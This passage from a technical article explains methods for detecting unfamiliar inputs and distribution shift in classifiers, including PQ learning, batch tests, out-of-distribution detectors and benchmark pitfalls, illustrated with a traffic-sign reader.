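| Disjoint supports, smooth density for P or Q | Yes | If also bounded |
| Disjoint supports, convex support for P | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, convex support and a density for P | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even if bounded |

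A bounded support can be covered by a finite number K of cubes with diagonal τ, and this gives a sample size. One example in a cube is enough for the detector to accept the whole cube. If a cube has probability p, the chance that a familiar input falls in it and all n examples miss it is p(1 − p)^n, which is at most 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. Over all K cubes, the detector therefore wrongly flags at most K/(e·n) of familiar inputs on average. If the support fits in a box of width 10τ, 225 cubes cover it in two dimensions, and about 8,300 examples are enough to bring the share down to 1%. In ten dimensions, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁵ cubes and 4 × 10¹⁶ examples.

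The sign reader does not clearly meet any of these conditions. Snow builds up gradually on a sign, so no fixed distance separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri note that Gaussian densities are smooth, but a Gaussian's support is the whole space, so no Q can have a support disjoint from it.

Practical detectors still work reasonably well on standard tests. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and test collections may have favourable properties like those in the table. They also point out that the theory measures the worst case over all pairs of P and Q, but nobody chooses test collections to defeat a particular detector.

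### Adding a sample of the new inputs

The sign reader's manufacturer could drive a car around Norway for a week and record photographs without labelling them. An algorithm given these photographs as a sample from Q can aim for something more useful than detecting unfamiliar inputs, because callers mostly want to know whether the model's answer is right, and an unfamiliar input does no harm if the model answers correctly.

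Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, define this goal as PQ learning. The algorithm receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and the system abstains on all other inputs. Let f be the function that gives the right answer. The algorithm succeeds if, with high probability,

Pr(x from P is not in S) + Pr(x from Q is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε

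The left-hand side adds the abstention rate on training inputs to the error rate on accepted new inputs. It leaves out the abstention rate on new inputs, because no algorithm can keep that rate low for every Q. If all the Norwegian photographs show signs buried in snow, the system should abstain on all of them.

The unlabelled sample is needed because a check based only on the training data cannot guard against concentrated errors. A model that is wrong on one image in a million can be wrong on every input if Q consists of copies of that image. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of spammers, who can find one indecent picture that passes a filter and send it repeatedly. They also mention lung scans of patients with COVID-19, which might each look normal to a system trained before 2019 but are suspicious as a group.

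Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a set C of candidate yes/no rules that contains f. It works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h from C that fits the labelled training examples.
2. Search C for a rule c that disagrees with h on as many accepted new inputs as possible while agreeing with it on the training examples. The score of c is the share of new inputs that are still accepted and on which c and h disagree, minus n + 1 times the share of training examples on which they disagree. A single disagreement on a training example is enough to make the score negative.
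3. If the best score is above ε, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When Rejectron stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the sampled new inputs that it accepts. Since f is one of the candidates and agrees with h on every training example, f would score above ε if h were wrong on a larger share, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

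The algorithm also never abstains on a training example. A standard VC-dimension argument then shows that it will rarely abstain on future inputs from P.

For example, suppose each candidate answers yes inside one interval and no outside it, and the training examples all lie between 0 and 10 and have the answer no. Rejectron can choose an h that always answers no. If many new inputs fall between 20 and 21, a candidate that answers yes only around them fits the training examples equally well, so the system abstains between 20 and 21. It still answers no to a single new input at −5, because one input is too few to push a score above ε, and an interval covering both that input and the cluster would also cover the training examples. Rejectron thus looks for the kind of ambiguity that the toy networks f1 and f2 showed at x = 3, but only where new inputs fall.

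With probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate on P is at most ε* and the error rate on accepted inputs from Q is at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8·d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

and d is the VC dimension of C. Half-spaces over ten features have a VC dimension of 11. With δ = 0.05 and 100,000 examples of each kind, the theorem limits abstentions to about 10% and errors to 21%. With ten million, the limits are 1.2% and 2.4%. If the VC dimension is a million, which is modest for a neural network, ε* reaches 10% only with about 20 billion labelled examples.

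Ignoring logarithmic factors, this rate is of order √(d/n), while ordinary learning has an error of order d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some sets of rules. Reaching 1% therefore takes on the order of 10,000·d examples instead of 100·d.

Rejectron also needs a way to find the best rule in C for any set of labelled examples, which can be computationally hard even when the rules are simple. The guarantee weakens if no rule in C is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs from both P and Q, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. If η is 1%, that limit is roughly 10%.

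Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified variant on handwritten letters, training it on lower-case letters and then giving it a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It kept a high accuracy and abstained mostly on capitals. They warn that abstaining can be unfair. If a group of people is missing from the training data, the system may abstain mostly on them, and collecting more varied data is then better than abstaining.

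### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

A simpler kind of check gives one verdict on the whole sample of new inputs. The algorithm again receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and it either rejects the sample or accepts it and returns a classifier. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) propose two requirements for such an algorithm in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*.

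- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's error on Q is at most ε, with high probability.
- **Completeness:** if Q is the same as P, it accepts, with high probability.

An algorithm that always rejects would be sound but not complete. Testing whether P and Q are the same would be both, but the resources such a test needs generally grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Klivans and colleagues instead compare only the properties of P and Q that matter for the set of rules in question.

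One method compares moments, which are averages of products of features. The average of x₁ is a moment of degree 1, and the average of x₁·x₂ is a moment of degree 2. The algorithm rejects the batch if its moments up to some degree differ noticeably from the known moments of P. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the labelled training examples and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, and moments determine its average. Take p₁(x) = x and p₂(x) = 0.9x + 0.1. The average of (p₁ − p₂)² is

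0.01 × (average of x²) − 0.02 × (average of x) + 0.01

If x has an average of 0 and an average square of 1, the result is 0.02 regardless of the rest of the distribution. Two polynomials that nearly agree on P must therefore nearly agree on any batch with the same moments.

The right answer f is a yes/no rule rather than a polynomial, so the method also requires two polynomials, one never above f and the other never below it. The average squared gap between them must be small on P. If the batch's moments match those of P, the gap is also small on the batch, so f can differ only slightly, on average, from the fitted polynomial there.

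The table gives running times for some sets of rules with d features, all for particular training distributions. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each to a single feature. O( ) leaves out constant factors, and Õ( ) also leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Rules | Training distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces with threshold 0 | Gaussian, or similar with a single peak | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
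| All half-spaces | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Intersections of ℓ half-spaces | Gaussian, or uniform over bits | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform over bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

Some of these are efficient only in a technical sense. With ε = 0.1 and a single half-space, the running time in the third row has an exponent of the order of 100. The second row is faster because it adds a second method for half-spaces that give both answers often enough. This method uses the labelled examples to narrow down the weights until the remaining candidates disagree only in a thin region, and the algorithm accepts the batch if few of its inputs fall there.

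For some sets of rules, no sound and complete batch check is fast. Klivans and colleagues proved this for convex sets, where the answer is yes inside a region without dents, and for monotone functions, where changing a bit from 0 to 1 can never change the answer from yes to no. The training distribution is Gaussian for convex sets and uniform over bits for monotone functions. In both cases, ordinary learning takes time of about 2^√d, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε, while any such check takes at least 2^(c·d) for some constant c. If c were 1 and d were 100, learning would take about a thousand steps and the check at least 10³⁰.

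An example with a 100-dimensional Gaussian P shows why convex sets are so hard. Suppose Q picks points at random from a secret list of ten billion points drawn from P. A batch of 10,000 inputs from Q will almost certainly contain no repeats, so it looks like a batch from P, and the algorithm must accept it to satisfy completeness. About 92% of the listed points are more than 9 units from the centre. A flat cut 9 units from the centre can remove any one of these points along with only about 10⁻¹⁹ of P's probability.

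The true region could be the whole space minus all these cuts, which is still convex. A million training examples would almost certainly all fall inside it, so the algorithm would learn to answer yes nearly everywhere. It would then be wrong on about 92% of the batch it accepted.

### The two models are equivalent

An algorithm for PQ learning, which can abstain on individual inputs, was already known to give a check that can reject a whole batch. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved the converse, even though rejecting a whole batch seems a much cruder ability. Any batch check that works for every training distribution can be turned into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in running time.

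Suppose the check takes a batch of m = 1,000 inputs. If it accepts a batch from Q, its classifier is accurate on Q and there is no need to abstain. If it usually rejects the batch, it has detected a difference between P and Q. Say it accepts 99% of batches from P and 59% of batches from Q. Start with a batch from P and replace its inputs one at a time with inputs from Q. The acceptance rate falls by 40 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.04 points or more. With the other 999 positions filled, the check becomes a test of a single input that is slightly more likely to accept an input from P than one from Q.

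Klivans and colleagues use this weak test to divide the inputs into two parts, run the batch check again within each part, and repeat. They stop dividing a region when one of these conditions holds:

- The batch check accepts there, so the system uses the classifier that it returns.
- Nearly all the inputs there come from Q, so the system abstains.
- Nearly all the inputs there come from P, so any answer will do, because few new inputs are affected.

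The number of rounds is on the order of m²·log(1/ε), or several million for a batch of 1,000 and ε = 0.01. The result therefore mainly shows which problems are solvable in principle.

The equivalence also has a discouraging consequence for half-spaces, which are among the simplest rules in machine learning. Kalai and Kanade showed in 2021 that PQ learning is as hard as reliable agnostic learning. For half-spaces, this makes it at least as hard as learning intersections of many half-spaces from examples, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method even for two. By the equivalence, this difficulty also applies to batch checks for half-spaces if P can be any distribution. They probably remain hard even if every input lies at a reasonable distance from the boundary between yes and no. An efficient check therefore has to assume something about the training distribution, as the checks in the previous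 table do, for example by requiring a Gaussian.

The algorithm can instead ask for the labels of points it chooses, before it receives any new inputs. Klivans and colleagues prove that PQ learning of half-spaces then takes polynomial time for any P and Q. Suppose the threshold is 0 and f(x) is +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum w·x. The algorithm draws random points from a Gaussian, asks for their labels, multiplies each point by its label and averages the results. The parts that do not point in the direction of w cancel out, so the average is close to w. The system then answers only when an input's weighted sum is far enough from 0 that the small error in the estimate of w cannot change its sign. If too many training inputs lie close to the boundary, the algorithm transforms the space to move a good share of them away from it, and repeats the procedure on the inputs that are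 left.

With this method, the system's answers are always right when it does not abstain, unless the learning stage failed, which is unlikely. The method needs many labels. For 100 features and inputs at least 0.1 from the boundary, the proof uses about 150 million. The chosen points must also have right answers. When the features are pixels, random points from a Gaussian look like television static, and nobody could label them with a speed limit.

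### Error and total variation distance

Another bound needs no set of rules and no special algorithm. Let E be the set of inputs on which a model h gives a wrong answer. By definition, the probabilities that P and Q give to E cannot differ by more than the total variation distance TV(P, Q), which means that

error on Q ≤ error on P + TV(P, Q)

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the same inequality for abstention rates. They note that one can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and changing it with probability TV(P, Q). Both the abstention rate and the error rate can increase only when the input changes.

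Suppose the sign reader's error in Germany is 3%. If one Norwegian photograph in ten shows snow and the rest are like German ones, the distance between the two distributions is 0.1, and the error in Norway is at most 13%, however badly the model reads snowy signs.

When P and Q have disjoint supports, the distance is 1 and the bound on the error is 103%, which is uninformative. The bound can also be far above the actual error at smaller distances. The sign reader described earlier had an overall error of 3% on data with 10% dusk images, and a haulage firm used it only at dusk. The distance between the two distributions is 0.9, so the bound is 93%, although the firm's actual error is 21%. A second inequality from Goldwasser and colleagues, again adapted from abstentions to errors, gives a tighter bound here. If no input is more than Λ times as likely under Q as under P, the error on Q is at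 most Λ times the error on P. Dusk images are ten times as common for the firm as in the test data, so Λ is 10 and the bound is 30%.

When inputs have many features, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is often close to 1 even if the change is harmless. For example, if the features are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, shifting every feature's average by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.04 for one feature, 0.38 for 100 features and more than 0.999999 for 10,000. A slightly brighter camera can also push the distance between old and new photographs close to 1. The model may read the new photographs as well as before, but the bound cannot show this.

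Researchers in domain adaptation, which studies how to move a model from one distribution to another, use narrower distances that compare P and Q only on the events that matter for a chosen set of rules. Klivans and colleagues (2024) note that reasonably sized samples are enough to estimate these distances, but all known algorithms for computing them take exponential time, even for half-spaces.

### What the guarantees take for granted

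PQ learning and batch checks both depend on a set of candidate rules. If the set contains every possible function, some candidate will disagree with h on any input that is not in the training data, so Rejectron can abstain wherever new inputs gather outside that data. With a smaller set, the candidates disagree on fewer inputs and the system can answer more often. But if the set leaves out the right rule, the candidates can all agree on a wrong answer. For the sign reader, an engineer would need a set that is certain to contain a correct reader of speed-limit signs but is limited enough to rule out most incorrect ones, and nobody has described such a set.

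The guarantees also assume that the right answer for each input stays the same, as Goldwasser and colleagues state. They therefore cover the extra snow in Norway but not the British signs in miles per hour. Those signs could pass every check in this section, because an unlabelled sample contains no information about what the signs mean.

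## Detectors that check inputs while the model runs

The impossibility theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but engineers can still build one that works for some kinds. Most engineers start from the classifier they already have. The detector runs beside the sign reader and checks whether each input is of a familiar kind, so the component can return "no answer" instead of a speed limit.

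### From a score to a flag

Engineers usually build such a check in four steps:

1. Choose a score S(x), a single number that should be high for images like the training data and low for others.
2. Compute the score for held-out images, which come from the same source as the training data but played no part in training.
3. Set a threshold λ that a chosen share of the held-out images, usually 95%, reach or exceed.
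4. In use, return the model's answer if S(x) ≥ λ, and otherwise flag the image or abstain.

No step requires an example of an unfamiliar image, but the check flags 5% of ordinary images. The fleet described earlier passes two million signs a day, so it would have about 100,000 false alarms a day. A lower threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more unfamiliar images through.

The usual baseline score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its answer. If z₁ to z_K are the model's raw scores for the K classes, then

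S(x) = max over c of e^(z_c) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the sign reader gives a raw score of 5 to the limit 50, 2 to the limit 30 and 0 to the other six limits. Its confidence in 50 is then 148.4/161.8, or 92%. Adding 10 to all eight raw scores leaves the confidence unchanged, and Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the confidence calculation discards information. Some detectors therefore use the largest raw score or the energy score, which is the logarithm of the denominator above.

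Other detectors use the features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Write h(x) for the features of image x, μ_c for their average over the training images of class c, and Σ for the table of their variances and covariances around those averages. The Mahalanobis score is

S(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared distance from the earlier Mahalanobis test, measured to the nearest class average and with its sign reversed. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, an image 3 units from the nearest average along the first feature has a squared distance of 9, while an image 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of 1. With 512 features and eight speed limits, the description takes about 135,000 numbers, however many training images there are. It is compact, but a caller cannot interpret it because the features have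 no meaning outside this trained network.

Activation monitors record which units of the network respond to an input. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, run the training data through the trained network and store the resulting activation patterns. In a simple version, a pattern has a 1 for each unit with a positive value and a 0 for every other unit. For each new image, the monitor counts the positions at which the image's pattern differs from each stored pattern (the Hamming distance) and warns if no stored pattern is close enough.

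*Into the Unknown* (2020) mentions monitors that store the most active units, or a box with the range of each unit's values for each class. Like the pixel boxes, these boxes have the weakness of accepting familiar values in unfamiliar combinations. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a softer version, in which the monitor counts the units whose values fall outside their ranges and flags the image if there are too many.

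*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a monitor that provably never warns about an input close enough to the training data, by a defined measure. In a small laboratory test, the monitor checked a network that marked points in a vehicle's camera images for the vehicle to steer by. It raised false alarms on 0.62% of ordinary images and warned substantially more often in the dark, at a construction site and on ice. The proof limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses.

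### How researchers score a detector

Researchers test a detector on held-out familiar images and on images they know to be unfamiliar, then report two measures.

The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for each threshold, the share of familiar images that the detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar images that it accepts. The area equals the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The earlier comparison of repaired density scores used the same measure.

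The other is the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95), the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. "Positive" here means "accepted as familiar". In work on activation monitors, "false positive" means a false alarm, which is the opposite error.

A detector with a high AUROC can still accept many unfamiliar images. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width, the FPR@95 is 5% at an AUROC of 0.99, 25% at 0.95, and 43% at 0.90.

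Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar images are. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the FPR@95 is 20%, then among a million images the detector flags 800 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones. It also flags 49,950 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are for unfamiliar images.

### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that adjusting these scores will not make them reliable. Confidence measures how sure the model is about which of its labels to assign, and feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are. Neither measures how likely the input is to have come from a different distribution than the training data. Training does not push a classifier to learn features that would reveal this unless they also help separate its classes.

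Their clearest example is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of these correctly, but the Mahalanobis score separated photographs of dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Telling aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart does not require any feature that distinguishes a cat from a dog. A smaller network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

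Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD (objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants). For each network and set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both familiar and unfamiliar examples. An ordinary detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so the oracle's score on held-out images approximates the best that any detector using those features could do. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets from the familiar images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might remove some of it.

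The choice of feature directions caused a larger part of the error. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on familiar and unfamiliar features together, kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number worked best, and computed the Mahalanobis score on those alone. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, this closed nearly all the gap to the oracle. But for one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. Engineers could therefore pick the right directions only if they already had the unfamiliar images.

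Confidence-based scores flag some familiar inputs and miss some unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs are familiar to the model but show several objects, so it is rightly unsure which label to give. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about the striped patterns in Textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar datasets, the softmax score had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

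Li and colleagues then examined the usual remedies:

- **Larger models.** Bigger networks with more varied training data did better. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score's FPR@95 was 77% for ResNet-50 and 56% for the largest model, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. But the oracle still had an error above 5% with this model's features, and much of the gap between the best detector and the oracle again came from irrelevant directions.
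- **Outlier exposure.** Engineers add a set of unfamiliar images to training and penalise the model for any preference among its labels on them. This improved detection of most new kinds of object but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the added photographs. It also made the model more than 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar objects, because training had taught it to be unsure about a wide range of images.
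- **An extra class for "anything else".** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.
- **Generative detectors.** These estimate the density of the training data, and their known reversals are only part of the problem. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with average 0, unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it treats −2 as being as suspicious as 2. A model whose average is far too low gives 0.92, the best possible. A better model of the familiar data can thus be a worse detector.

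The best possible detector, like the likelihood ratio, needs a model of the unfamiliar inputs, which training data cannot supply. Li convincingly explains why no single score works everywhere, but does not show that every detector fails in practice, since that depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive.

### Results depend on the unfamiliar images

Defenders of detectors can reply that detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, groups its unfamiliar sets into near ones, which resemble the training images, and far ones, which differ more obviously. The table gives recent AUROC figures. The softmax rows come from *AOE* (2026), and the Mahalanobis and outlier-exposure rows are averages of results that Liang and colleagues report. The last row, from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), covers one near set and one far set for a vision-language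 model, which compares an image with written class names.

| Familiar images | Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet | Vision-language model | 0.84 | 0.97 |

All these results are much better than guessing, but the detectors still accept many images they should reject. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that, at the usual threshold, the softmax detector accepted 55% of near images and 35% of far ones, while the Mahalanobis detector accepted 79% and 62%.

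Even the ranking of detectors depends on the test set. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.90 on Textures but 0.64 on a set of iNaturalist plant images. The softmax score had 0.82 on Textures and 0.88 on the plant images. The better choice between the two therefore depends on whether the user expects unfamiliar textures or unfamiliar plants.

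Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured how much detectors' performance depends on the unfamiliar images, using a single classifier that is right on 91.5% of ImageNet images. They tried 21 detectors on each of 15 unfamiliar sets and kept the best detector for each set. The FPR@95 ranged from 1.2% for a set of plants to 65% for their own new set. These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in use, because nobody would know which of the 21 to pick.

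Their set consists of 655 images from ImageNet's test collection that show something outside its 1,000 classes. For example, the original annotators had labelled a Denison barb, a small fish, as an electric ray. Two annotators checked each candidate independently, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Because these images came through the same collection process as images of the 1,000 classes, a detector cannot rely on differences in photographic style. The 95% margin of error for a set this size is below 4 percentage points, so chance does not explain the 17-point gap to the next hardest set.

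Rozumnyi and colleagues also gave vision-language models a second list of names, for things outside the 1,000 classes, and flagged images that matched this list better than the class names. The eight models' average FPR@95 was 58.6% when a language model wrote the list and 13.8% when the list contained the true names of the unfamiliar objects. As in Li's oracle experiment, the features held most of the necessary information, but using it required knowing in advance which unfamiliar objects would appear.

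*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) shows how this requirement can inflate published results. Many researchers fit their detector on some unfamiliar images and test it on other images from the same set. Lee and Kang did this with a linear detector on the features, then repeated the fit without any images from the test set's source. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Familiar images | No fitting | Fitted and tested on the same source | Fitted on other sources |
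|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on a new source than a formula with no fitted parameters. Lee and Kang explain this geometrically. Δ is the shift from the average features of familiar inputs to those of the test set, measured in units of the features' spread, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other unfamiliar sets. A detector fitted on the test set's source separates the two groups by ‖Δ‖ standard deviations, while one fitted on the other sets separates them by ‖Δ‖·cos θ. For the ImageNet networks, ‖Δ‖ averaged about 3.55 and cos θ about 0.49, so the separation falls to about 1.7 standard deviations.

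Fitting is harmless when there are few parameters to fit. With a single constant chosen on the set that the benchmark designates for this purpose, the two ways of testing gave results that differed by at most 0.0002.

Mistakes in benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted one of the training classes as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that several older ImageNet test sets contain images of the 1,000 training classes, and that a detector is penalized for correctly accepting them.

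### Checking a whole batch

Some changes in the inputs can't be detected from scores computed on one input at a time. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that, under a mild condition, such a score has the same distribution under the training data as under at least two other distributions. Suppose the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian and the score is their density. If only positive inputs arrive, the distribution of scores doesn't change, because the density depends only on the distance from 0. Each input is still typical by itself, but the average of a batch is now about 0.8 instead of 0, a difference that is obvious with 20 inputs.

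*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser et al., 2018) studies checks that compare a batch of new inputs with a sample of data like the training data. The checks first reduce each input to a few numbers, because statistical tests are weak on raw high-dimensional data. They then apply a two-sample test, which computes how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution. They raise an alarm if that probability is below a limit such as 5%.

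The classifier itself can do the reduction, as in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). That method compares how often the model predicts each label on the new batch and on held-out data. If the class frequencies change but the images within each class look as before, the frequencies of the predicted labels change whenever the true ones do, provided that the model's confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix records how often the model gives each answer for each true class. A model that answered 30 and 80 equally often for both signs would not meet this condition, because its prediction frequencies would stay the same if every 30 sign were replaced with an 80 sign. The method also sometimes catches other changes, such as covariate shift.

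Batch tests can thus detect that a lorry fleet has switched to motorways, even though each photograph would pass any check of single images. They can also detect a slight drop in the sign reader's confidence caused by snow, which is too small to make any single photograph suspicious but shows up in the average over a week. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a test of this kind, which compares the average uncertainty of two samples.

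The number of inputs needed to detect a change depends mainly on its size. The table gives textbook estimates for a test that raises false alarms 5% of the time and catches the change 80% of the time, assuming a very large held-out sample.

| Change in the batch | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| Share of signs read as 120 rises from 10% to 20% | about 85 |
| Share of signs read as 120 rises from 10% to 11% | about 7,200 |
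| Average confidence falls by 0.5 standard deviations | about 30 |
| Average confidence falls by 0.1 standard deviations | about 780 |

To detect a shift one-tenth as large in an average, a test needs 100 times as many inputs. The inputs also have to be independent, so 30 video frames of one sign count as roughly one input. A manufacturer that runs the test every day at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about every 20 days if nothing changes.

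A batch test does not identify which of the sign reader's inputs are the problem, and one cat among 1,000 signs barely changes any average. The test also becomes more sensitive to harmless differences as the batch grows, so with a million photographs, even a slightly brighter camera will set it off.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain or wrong

A check may be meant to detect an unfamiliar input, an uncertain model, or a wrong answer. These conditions often do not coincide, as four images for the sign reader show.

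| Image | Unfamiliar? | Model uncertain? | Answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July photograph from Austria, read correctly | Yes | No | No |
| German sign so far away that 30 and 80 look alike | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Motorway roadworks showing 80, read as 120 | No | No | Yes |
| Cat, read as 50 with high confidence | Yes | No | Yes |

The softmax score measures uncertainty, so it can catch only the distant sign. A Mahalanobis score or an activation monitor measures how unfamiliar an input is, to the extent that the network's features reflect this. Either might catch the cat, but might also reject the Austrian photograph, which the model reads correctly. None of these checks is likely to catch the roadworks, where the model relies on a shortcut.

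Li and colleagues argue that using a network's outputs to detect covariate shift works against the network's design. Engineers design networks to give the same answer when an object moves across the picture or the light changes, so if a network succeeds, its outputs no longer reveal the change. For noisy images or images from a new hospital, Li and colleagues think users may prefer a model that handles the change to one that flags it.

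Jaziri and colleagues add that the right response to an unfamiliar input depends on why it is unfamiliar. Engineers may want to discard a corrupted image but collect and label images of a new kind of sign. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, existing detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well but were poor at telling different kinds of unfamiliar image apart, because the scores for those kinds overlapped too much.

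Selective classification deals more directly with wrong answers. Engineers use labelled held-out images to set a confidence threshold below which the model abstains. Suppose the sign reader makes 300 errors on 10,000 test images, and 200 of them are among the 500 images with the lowest confidence. Abstaining on those 500 leaves 100 errors in 9,500 answers, which lowers the error rate from 3% to about 1%. The threshold depends on measured errors rather than on resemblance to the training data. Cheng and colleagues evaluated their activation monitor in a similar way and reported that it flagged a significant portion of the misclassified test images with few false alarms.

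In both cases the measured benefit applies only to inputs like the test images. Confidence may relate to error differently in Norway, and only labels can show whether it does. If the manufacturer labelled 400 randomly chosen Norwegian photographs and the model read 97% of them correctly, the manufacturer would know the model's accuracy there to within about 1.7 percentage points, without using a detector.

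## Ranges that practitioners already derive from training data

Engineers, chemists and map-makers have several methods for deriving explicit input ranges from training data. Their task is often easier than that of a detector's callers, who cannot determine a range of inputs from its threshold. The models in these fields often take a modest number of named quantities, such as a flight's duration, a molecule's weight or a region's rainfall.

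### Schemas for tables of data

A schema is a list of rules for the columns of a table. Software can draft one by recording what each column contains, and engineers then correct the draft. For a table of flights, the result might look like this (the limits are invented):

| Column | Rule |
|---|---|
| Airline | never missing, one of 20 known codes |
| Departure time | whole number from 0 to 1,439 (minutes after midnight) |
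| Arrival time | whole number from 0 to 1,439 |
| Duration | whole number from 20 to 700 (minutes) |

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google, 2019) argues that checking the data deserves as much attention as improving the algorithm. A summary of this work, also titled *Data validation for machine learning* (2019), describes three components that run whenever a new batch of data arrives. An analyser computes statistics over the batch, a validator checks the batch against a schema, and a unit tester runs the training code on synthetic data that fit the schema. Google validates petabytes of data this way every day, according to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*.

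The unit tester can uncover hidden preconditions. For example, if the training code takes the logarithm of the duration and the schema allows a duration of 0, a synthetic flight of 0 minutes breaks the code. The engineers can then raise the schema's minimum or change the code.

Amazon's tool Deequ also profiles large datasets and suggests constraints from the profiles. According to *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, the tool can derive thresholds from past measurements of data quality.

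These checks are good at catching bugs. If a program starts to record durations in hours, a flight of 230 minutes appears as 3.8 and fails the rule. They also produce false alarms. If a table has 1,000 columns and each column's check wrongly fails 1% of batches, each batch sets off ten false alarms on average. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem. In a case study at a large technology company, its method had on average 2.1 times the precision (the share of alarms that point to a real problem) of an earlier one.

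Schemas still depend on people for the meaning of a column. A column of whole numbers may hold codes instead of quantities, which makes a minimum and maximum useless, so Google's format lets engineers mark such columns. A schema also describes only the data that arrived, and contains no information about the model or how well it handles those data. The Deequ paper leaves tests for particular kinds of model to future work.

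### Relations between columns

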